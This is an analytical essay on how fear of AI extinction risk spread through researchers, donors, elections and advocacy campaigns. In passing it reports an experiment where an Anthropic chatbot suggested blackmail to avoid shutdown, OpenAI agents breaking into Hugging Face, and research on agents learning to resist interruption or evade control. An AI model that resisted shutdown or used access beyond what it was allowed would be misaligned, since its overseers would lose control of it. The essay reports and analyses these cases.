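DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, has the earlier link to these writers. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The toxoplasma of AGI doom and capabilities*, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg commented on *Overcoming Bias*, received prize money from the Singularity Institute for his work and took part in its 2010 Singularity Summit. The commenter adds that Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the summit, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first major venture funder. For the account of how they met Thiel, the commenter relied on a tweet by Altman and a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote.

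If this account is right, the institute's network helped DeepMind get funding, but that doesn't explain where Legg's views on risk came from. The commenter was unsure whether Yudkowsky's circle had influenced Legg or whether he came from the same milieu. Legg had already done his own research on general machine intelligence by the time of the summit, and the commenter credits him with popularising the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

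Later contacts between DeepMind and Oxford are easier to document. Bostrom spoke at the company in September 2014. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute published a paper on agents that people can safely interrupt. They studied how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid interruptions, a problem close to the old worry about machines that resist shutdown.

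For OpenAI, the best evidence is *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded the company. He argued that a machine could kill everyone without malice, while pursuing some other goal, and called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". This shows that he had read the book and was using much the same argument before OpenAI existed. It doesn't show that the book first made him worry, and the phrase suggests he had already read other things on the subject.

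In a February 2023 tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman knew first-hand how OpenAI was started, but perhaps not how DeepMind was funded. He also had a reason to exaggerate, because the tweet was a jab at a critic. Yudkowsky had been warning that companies like OpenAI would destroy humanity, and Altman replied that nobody had done more than Yudkowsky to accelerate AGI.

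Musk told a different story in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes his conclusion: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" Even if his account is accurate, Musk was already worried when he asked the question, so the quarrel could explain why he wanted a rival to Google but not where his fear came from.

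Musk also had a reason to emphasise safety, since his suit accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims. But both Musk and Altman have said they wanted OpenAI to develop AGI safely for the benefit of humanity, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that evidence submitted before the trial described a 2015 agreement between them to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would.

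At OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman described a somewhat different danger from Bostrom's. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman wanted to avoid "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Altman expected OpenAI's software to surpass human intelligence and thought that making it freely available would help. Sharing the software addresses the danger of one company or person having too much power, but it does much less about a machine that nobody can control, which was the problem in the book Altman had praised.

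Concern about safety also led Dario Amodei, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, to leave OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. By then, people who had read the same books and knew one another were running competing laboratories.

### How Oxford claimed the credit

British universities submit accounts of their research's effects to a national assessment that influences their funding. For the 2021 round, the University of Oxford submitted *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, which credits *Superintelligence* and the Future of Humanity Institute with changing public understanding, government policy, company practice and philanthropy.

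The claim about the public has the weakest support. Oxford reported more than 250,000 copies sold, translations into 31 languages and more than 7 million people reached. The last figure matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk on TED's site (4.8 million) and YouTube (2.2 million). One person can account for several views, and many viewers may have stopped early or already agreed. Oxford also cited dozens of readers who said publicly that the book had changed their minds. Their statements are evidence about those readers, but the university had no sample of readers whom the book left unmoved. The British polls suggest a limit on the book's effect, because if only 5% of people picked AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2016, two years after publication, the book can't have been responsible for more than those five points.

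On policy, Oxford cited parliamentary committees that took evidence from institute staff and then made recommendations. One committee proposed a standing commission on AI, and another wanted more funding for doctoral students and more attention to how research might be misused. The testimony may not have caused these recommendations, and neither committee's were mainly about extinction.

Oxford's claim about philanthropy rests on better evidence. The chief executive of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2016 that *Superintelligence* was among the things that convinced him AI risk was important. He was the decision-maker, he was describing his own reasons, and he wrote four years before Oxford compiled its case. A later testimonial from a programme officer at the same funder deserves less weight because the officer emailed it for the case study.

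The case study credits institute researchers "led by Miles Brundage" with contributing to an OpenAI report of April 2020, but Oxford's own staff list shows Brundage leaving in August 2018. The institute also trained or employed people who carried its concerns into laboratories, an influence that sales figures don't measure. Brundage, for example, reviewed Bostrom's book favourably in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) while at Arizona State University, joined the institute a year later and then moved to OpenAI.

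The case study doesn't mention Yudkowsky or address whether advances in AI would have changed minds without the book. It is good evidence that certain influential people read Bostrom and took him seriously, but it can't show how much less concern there would have been without him. To estimate that, Oxford might have compared countries where the translation appeared early with countries where it appeared late.

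### A small network or several separate discoveries?

Some people clearly came to worry about AI without the influence of Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Wiener, Good and Fredkin wrote about the danger before either man had published anything. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner discussed it in a 2004 book, and MIRI later judged that his analysis seemed independent of its own tradition. That judgement is believable partly because MIRI gained nothing from it. Posner's argument also differed from Bostrom's. He feared that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species", whereas Bostrom's paper-clip machine causes a disaster by pursuing the goal that people gave it.

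Russell's influences are harder to trace. He spoke out before *Superintelligence* appeared, and in 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960. This suggests that Russell's concern didn't come from the book, but the wider network could still have influenced him. Selman's slides summarise Russell's approach as "Friendly AI by design", and "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term. Selman may have chosen the label himself, but either way the Singularity Institute's vocabulary had reached senior AI researchers.

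The case that a small network spread the worry is strongest for organisations. Wiener and Posner persuaded readers, but the institutes, forums and conferences that recruited people and introduced them to investors came largely from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their acquaintances. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the result as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In their account, the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence*, join a forum, take a job at an AI company and then write research that later students read.

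This explains how a small group could keep growing and place its members in laboratories. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine parallel communities, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusual. Most academic fields also have conferences, prizes, career advice and members who share assumptions. We also can't infer from the community's existence whether its members persuaded newcomers or attracted people who already agreed.

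Roytburg and Miller measured how closed the field is by mapping who wrote with whom in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (which concentrates on present harms such as bias). The papers came from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and the map covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps, well above what chance would produce. But the data begin in 2020, when the laboratories had already taken up the subject. Roytburg and Miller also sorted papers by keywords, so a technical study of reliability could count as safety work even if its authors did not fear extinction.

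The network's habits may help explain why the public heard so little. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition. That fits both the flat British polls and a history in which the decisive steps were a book recommendation, a summit and a few private conversations.

Accounts of this period may overstate the network's role because its members left unusually good records. Their blog posts and forum archives survive, and most chronologies and histories come from people in or near the field. An engineer who worried alone at a company in 1995 would have left little trace. Researchers' views are also hard to reconstruct, because the AI Impacts surveys began in 2016, after the book, the open letter and the founding of OpenAI, and have no earlier figure for comparison.

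## Did donors' money create the concern?

The institutes that spread the concern to AI laboratories depended on very few donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, name the investor Peter Thiel as the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute and write that the field began modestly, with a small group of private donors. Jaan Tallinn was another early donor. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which awarded $7 million to 37 projects in its first round of grants.

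Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 and soon became the largest funder of work on it. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency valued at $665 million. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for less than a year before the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

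Giving has since grown a great deal. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, has estimates for each funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund in the table is Tallinn's.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
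| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | about $29 million | about $50 million |

The 2025 column adds up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient gave 72%. Many of the entries are rough. Coefficient's $400 million comes from its public list of grants, so it leaves out any unpublished grants, and it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first.

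### Why the totals differ so much

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture whose work Sacks cited, has published several totals. Two early summaries came to $500 million and $883 million. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she then pointed out that both had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, which came from a single gift of cryptocurrency. Including it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

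Her map of October 2026 totals $2.879 billion, of which about 71%, or roughly $2 billion, is from Coefficient. The map mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projected commitments. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, part of an online reference that uses AI to check its facts, puts Coefficient's grants for AI safety at $336 million in the decade or so after 2014. Adding the $400 million for 2025 and all of the $1 billion expected for 2026 gives about $1.7 billion. The sum is approximate because these sources define AI safety differently, but most of it is very recent money, almost none of which had been granted when concern first jumped in 2023.

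Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $8 million to a research group, the two grants total $18 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. Such transfers are common in the field. Coefficient, for example, funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own.

The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. The figure combines $5.9 billion that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already given with $37.8 billion that they have pledged. *The $43 Billion Machine* also reports more than $611 million in political giving. A press release from the group described the money already spent as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes", so even the group doesn't present the total as spending on fear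 of AI.

A sum that large probably includes a lot of giving that has nothing to do with AI. By Longterm Wiki's count, AI safety made up about 8% of the more than $4 billion that Coefficient had given since 2014, so a total of everything these donors give would mostly count other causes. Reid (2026) announced in November, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient's commitments to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell now total $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, including at least $2 billion for malaria.

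The pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders also don't explain how concern grew, because money that nobody has given yet can't have changed anyone's mind in 2023. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which could matter a great deal in later years.

Pixel Envy's blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises the New York Post for repeating the Bull Moose figures without mentioning who was behind them. The Bull Moose Project has financial links to the Conservative Partnership Institute and shares its address. President Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute. These links are a reason to check the figures, though not evidence that they are wrong.

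*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy in the field around 2023, and that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. These sums help show who pays for safety research, but an estimate of how donors affected public opinion should exclude them, because governments mostly began paying after the concern had risen.

### How a grant could make someone worry

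A grant for AI safety usually pays for someone's time. It affects the public only if that person produces something and a journalist, official or campaigner then passes it on to people who had not already heard it. This can happen by at least four routes, and the evidence for each is weaker at the steps closer to the public.

The first way donors' money could create concern is by paying researchers' salaries. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The link between donor and news event is unusually direct here. But OpenAI chose to call in investigators and could have hired others, so the alarm of September 2026 might have been almost as great without the grant.

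Donors' money also funds student groups, courses and fellowships. BlueDot has offered training since 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Such programmes could plausibly increase the number of people who work on AI risk. However, applicants are usually interested already, so counting the graduates who enter the field exaggerates the effect. If 60 of 100 fellows later work on AI safety, and so do 45 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, the fellowship accounts for about 15 of the 60 careers. Organisers could make this comparison from their admissions records if they kept track of the people they rejected.

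The third route is through government. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of a donor-funded pipeline into federal jobs is evidence that the money put people in positions to shape policy, but not that they changed policy, let alone public opinion.

The fourth is the media. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic support organisations that warn about AI. Such criticism has also targeted the Tarbell Center, which funds journalists who cover AI. Funding a reporter probably produces more articles about AI. To show that it also produced concern, a critic would need evidence that the outlets would otherwise have published less alarming articles and that readers changed their minds.

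Some of the clearest evidence of paid persuasion comes from the AI industry's side. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the industry's main election fund, launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. In reporting quoted by Pixel Envy, the journalist Taylor Lorenz found that a marketing agency working for the group was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. She knew about the offers because the agency had pitched her too.

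### Research or publicity?

The examples suggest that donors mainly funded research and training, whereas one would expect donors who set out to frighten the public to spend most of their money on publicity. Musk's gift went largely to research projects, and Open Philanthropy funded technical work at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit funder, has supported a New York University programme on the ethics of AI minds, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law and AI, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Tallinn is more openly political, and his fund's priorities include speed limits, off-switches and liability laws for AI.

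Campos and Schiff contrast this approach with the climate and animal welfare movements, which early on presented their causes as social problems and sought mass support. AI safety instead began as a technical project led by an elite.

Still, a small share of a large budget can buy a lot of publicity. Just 5% of Coefficient's 2025 grants would be $20 million, twice the size of Build American AI's campaign. The bulletin doesn't sort grants by purpose, so the share that went to communications could be higher or lower than that. Research can also create publicity, since a striking experiment makes news whatever its funder intended.

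### Was the distrust manufactured?

Roytburg reported Sacks's view that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had reshaped the American debate. Weiss-Blatt similarly argues that the network of groups is "a top down one" and not a grassroots movement.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has great potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing those risks. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since called creating guardrails "a really natural role for philanthropy to play", because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves (Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Both statements defend the spending without disputing that it might have raised concern. Adelstein replied that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than its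 critics suggest. This is a fair objection to claims of a plot, but hundreds of groups that never coordinate can still change public opinion if they all warn about the same thing.

Sacks's evidence was that 83% of people in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in much more than donors, including how freely people can criticise a technology the government promotes. The gap is also older than the recent spending. In late 2021, the polling firm Ipsos found that the figures were 78% in China and 35% in the United States. If American donors had been turning the public against AI between the two surveys, the American figure should have fallen, but it rose by four points.

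### Did concern follow the money?

Concern first jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, starting just after FTX collapsed and the field lost one of its largest donors. If current spending drove opinion, one would expect concern to fall after funding fell.

Spending and concern also didn't rise and fall together over the next two years. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, and about $50 million in 2024. Concern rose in 2023 but fell in 2024, and such a small change in spending can't explain that reversal.

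Donations may instead have acted with a delay. The Future of Life Institute received Buterin's gift in 2021 and published its letter calling for a pause two years later. Earlier grants had also helped build up a group of researchers and organisations with arguments ready for journalists when ChatGPT made them curious. If so, donors didn't start the rise in concern in 2023, but they may have influenced what people worried about. Timing alone can't rule this out, because a delay of unknown length can fit almost any trend in concern.

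Donors' money matches the second rise in concern better than the first, but most of the money given in 2025 came too late to explain that year's recovery. Coefficient's giving reached $400 million in 2025, about eight times the 2024 figure, although some of the increase may come from a broader definition. YouGov's measure of concern had already recovered from 37% in March to 43% in June, and a grant made in 2025 has to pay for hiring and months of work before the public can see any result.

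AI progress is a confounder here too, partly because some of the largest safety donors own shares in AI companies. The same advances that frighten people can also give these donors more money to donate. Stan argues that because the field depends on AI wealth, independent scrutiny of AI companies now rises and falls with their valuations.

### What both sides spent on the 2026 elections

Election spending is easier to trace than charitable giving because American super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, must report it. Totals for 2026 still vary. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Much of that money was still unspent, and the total combines donations from OpenAI's leaders and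 from Anthropic, although they backed opposite sides.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by November 6, super PACs that wanted light regulation had spent $27.9 million, and those that wanted more regulation had spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

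The main group against strict regulation, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic is a major backer of Public First and gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit. But Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the use of its money on elections, so the $40 million should not be counted as election spending.

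Not everyone on the side of regulation feared extinction. Gage's $44.4 million total includes Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by a former Kamala Harris campaign official. Gage classes both as populists, who object mainly to who controls AI. Treating the whole sum as spending by "doomers" would therefore misdescribe some of the donors.

A large share of the money went to one contest, the June Democratic primary for a New York seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

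In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. All ten candidates the populist groups targeted lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, because most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's results support the warning, because its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats if its money had been decisive.

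The election money came too late to have caused most of the growth in concern. By December 2025 the Observatory's measure of awareness had already risen from 7% to 24%, and the two networks had been operating for only a few months. In several cases, opinion influenced spending instead. Sledge found that AI super PACs cut back sharply after the primaries as the public turned against data centres and worried about jobs. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation, partly because OpenAI's staff rebelled. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October Leading the Future had received no new donations for a full quarter.

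The investor Jacob Eliosoff told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to regulation after seeing how much Leading the Future had raised. The group's fundraising may therefore have increased donations to its opponents, an effect that comparing the two sides' totals would not show.

Both sides spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, but public opinion moved in only one direction. This is evidence against the idea that whoever spends the most on persuasion decides what the public thinks. The evidence is weak because most of the money went to particular candidates in a few dozen districts, and the totals exclude the ordinary advertising that companies use to promote AI.

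### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some critics think the donors' motive is profit. Bass (2026) alleged on social media that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. In his account, Anthropic's growth enriches the foundation, which pays groups that warn about AI. The warnings create demand for regulation and for safety evaluators, some of whom the foundation also supports, and this helps Anthropic grow further.

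Bass's figures are unconfirmed, but safety donors do own stakes in AI companies. Macroscopic Ventures invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Coefficient has promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth invested in AI.

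The weakest part of Bass's argument is the claim that fear of extinction benefits Anthropic. Fear might benefit the company if it leads to regulation that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals can. But a frightened public could also demand that governments halt the development of advanced AI, which would destroy much of the value of Anthropic's stock. A donor with billions in Anthropic shares therefore has a reason to prefer mild warnings to calls for a ban. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If Williams is right, donors' stakes in Anthropic have probably made their message less alarming than it would otherwise have been.

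These donors' stakes in Anthropic are a good reason not to assume that they, or the groups they fund, are disinterested. But the stakes can't explain why the giving began, because Tallinn and Moskovitz were both funding work on AI risk before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

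## What did advocacy campaigns add?

For about a decade, donors and campaigners tried to convince officials, academics and executives that AI was dangerous. In about 2025, several groups began paying for videos aimed at the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced content creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One speaker was Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded Palisade Research to show policymakers how AI can evade control. He eventually decided that the field had plenty of such research but too few people who could explain it to the public.

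The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, after job losses and harm to human relationships. Many of the campaigners' new messages are therefore about more than extinction. Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders and labour unions all endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". People can sign it because they fear for their jobs, so the signatures are a poor measure of fear of extinction.

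Among the main groups, the Future of Life Institute pays other people to make content. It has funded 30 projects since 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. PauseAI organises protests and recruits volunteers who want to halt the most advanced AI development. There is little evidence about why volunteers join, though the video creator Michaël Trazzi reports that one interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy led many people to sign up.

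The Center for AI Safety is best known for its 2023 statement on extinction, but critics also accuse it of campaigning under another name. *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports a claim by the writer Jordan Schachtel that members of the Center founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, as a kind of Trojan horse. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group linked to Sacks, so he has an interest in making the charge. Humans First had no visible success with conservatives as a whole, since about as many of them worried about AI ending humanity in September 2026 as in 2023.

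### ControlAI's briefings of legislators

ControlAI, based in Britain, asks legislators for a meeting, explains the risk of extinction, then asks them to support a public statement. One staff member held over 150 meetings with British parliamentarians and their teams between September 2024 and February 2026. According to ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, the group briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little over a year, and more than 110 British lawmakers recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 British supporters in July. By March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026).

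In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes spending at least half an hour with each of more than 135 lawmakers during a first year as ControlAI's only representative in Canada. Over 40 lawmakers now publicly support the Canadian statement. If all of them had a briefing first, about 30% of those briefed went on to sign. The signatories make up a little over 9% of Canada's roughly 428 MPs and senators.

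The statement would not have existed without ControlAI, so the signatures clearly depend on the campaign. It is harder to tell whether the briefings changed anyone's mind. Legislators who accept a meeting about extinction may already be worried, and the statement may only have given them a place to say so. ControlAI could have tested this by inviting a random half of a list of legislators first and comparing what the two halves said in public a few months later.

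The group also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Two of its staff testified in Canada, as did people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so campaigners had access. To find out whether the hearings would have happened anyway, a researcher could ask the committee's members who proposed them and why.

Support for a statement has not yet led to a law. Legislators in Britain and the United States have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo (2026), *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

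### Paid videos and a book

ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode the group sponsored on Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, drew 1.8 million. Almost all of the group's reach on YouTube therefore came from other creators' audiences.

If each of those 3.4 million views had come from a different American adult who went from unworried to worried, national concern would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points, too little for a poll of 1,100 people to detect. The true effect must be much smaller, because some viewers live abroad, some watched both videos and some were already worried. Not all the sponsored videos discuss the worst outcomes, and Green said in a statement that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

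A video's title can have a large effect on how many people watch it. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The video's argument hadn't changed, so the extra views show what makes people click but don't tell us whether the argument convinced them.

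Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Reliable sales figures aren't public, and opinion polls show no obvious jump in concern. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity was nearly the same about six months after publication as three months before. A ten-point rise would have been visible unless something else had cancelled it out, but the polls couldn't distinguish a rise of a few points from chance. Unprompted awareness did rise between April 2024 and December 2025, but the book was on sale for only the last three months of that period, so the rise can't be credited to it. The closest thing to a measured effect is the Harvard survey, in which Soares's audience became somewhat more worried over the course of his talk.

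Opponents say the campaigns may also have encouraged violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about the book. This suggests that the suspect knew of the book, but not that it led to the attack.

### Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

Donors who pay for videos would like to know which ones are worth the money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a score modelled on the way charity evaluators compare health programmes:

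quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of reaching this audience, on a scale where a random person in the world counts as 1. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say. The score is the result divided by the cost, including the creator's unpaid time.

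Miles's own channel makes a convenient example. Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million minutes watched and a cost of $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years. They gave his audience a value of 12. His Qf is 1 by definition, and if Qm is also 1, the score is

(31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1) / $1 million ≈ 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

By comparison, a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people buys about 8 unadjusted minutes of viewing per dollar, or about 24 if American viewers are given triple weight.

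The result depends heavily on rough inputs. Miles replied that his channel had logged 46.4 million minutes, that his videos for the channel Computerphile added an estimated 97.3 million, and that his grants came to only about $300,000. Those numbers would raise his score to about 5,700, though the $300,000 leaves out the unpaid time that the $1 million was meant to cover. Trazzi recalculated the score of his own TikTok clips and got 389 instead of the published 18.

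Miles's score also depends heavily on the audience value of 12, without which it would be 32. Abramovitch chose that value after asking about 50 people, mostly at social venues in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. They all thought of Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Those three careers are better evidence of influence than the 31.6 million minutes, but they enter the formula only through a guess about the whole audience.

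Even with perfect data, the score would measure attention rather than changed beliefs. An already convinced viewer who watches for an hour adds sixty times as much to the score as a newcomer who becomes worried after one minute. Several readers also objected that a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch agreed that returns diminish, but thought they do so too slowly to matter, and argued that long videos are more likely to make people act.

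*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) compares two videos. The first, by a small channel called Siliconversations, was devoted to getting viewers to email their representatives through a ControlAI tool. It had at most 80,000 views and produced more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. The second, a more elaborate collaboration between ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, according to people at both organisations who spoke to Trazzi. It would have needed at least 35,000 emails to match the first video's rate. Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who act. This measure is closer to political action, but like a view count, it doesn't show whether a video changed anyone's beliefs, since the people most willing to write may already have been worried.

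The Existential Risk Observatory's founder suggested surveying people before and after they see a media item, and reported that an average of 22% changed their minds and stayed persuaded. Multiplying such rates by estimated readership gave a total of 1.8 million people persuaded. The founder conceded that the readership estimates, mostly based on circulation, may be too high.

### The campaign against effective altruism

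Sacks had complained about "doomers" since 2025, and other officials joined in during mid-September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", one of a series of pro-AI memes (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

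A week later, a memo by a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House was circulating inside it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", put "shrimp over families", and owed its network partly to Dario Amodei. Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela has said she doesn't identify with the term.

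Two investigations then accused opposite sides of coordinating. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts of all nine kinds spiked immediately after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry advocacy groups such as Leading the Future. Others belonged to commentators with no known ties to industry, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

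*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A congressman introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" two days later, and on July 28 about 1,300 employees of AI companies published a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter, and Wang traced their leaders and funders to effective altruism through old jobs, conference talks, forum accounts and political donations.

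Both publications have a point of view. Model Republic, which published Johnston's analysis, belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, and the Stanford Review, which published Wang's, is a conservative student paper. Both writers infer a plan largely from timing and connections, which is weak evidence. Even without coordination, hundreds of people who dislike AI safety groups would have posted after the same viral thread, and people who already feared AI would have spoken up after the same break-out. Johnston chose accounts because they were making the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all critics have industry ties. The links Wang found are unsurprising in a field where a few funders support most organisations, and the congressman gave the break-out itself as the reason for the bill.

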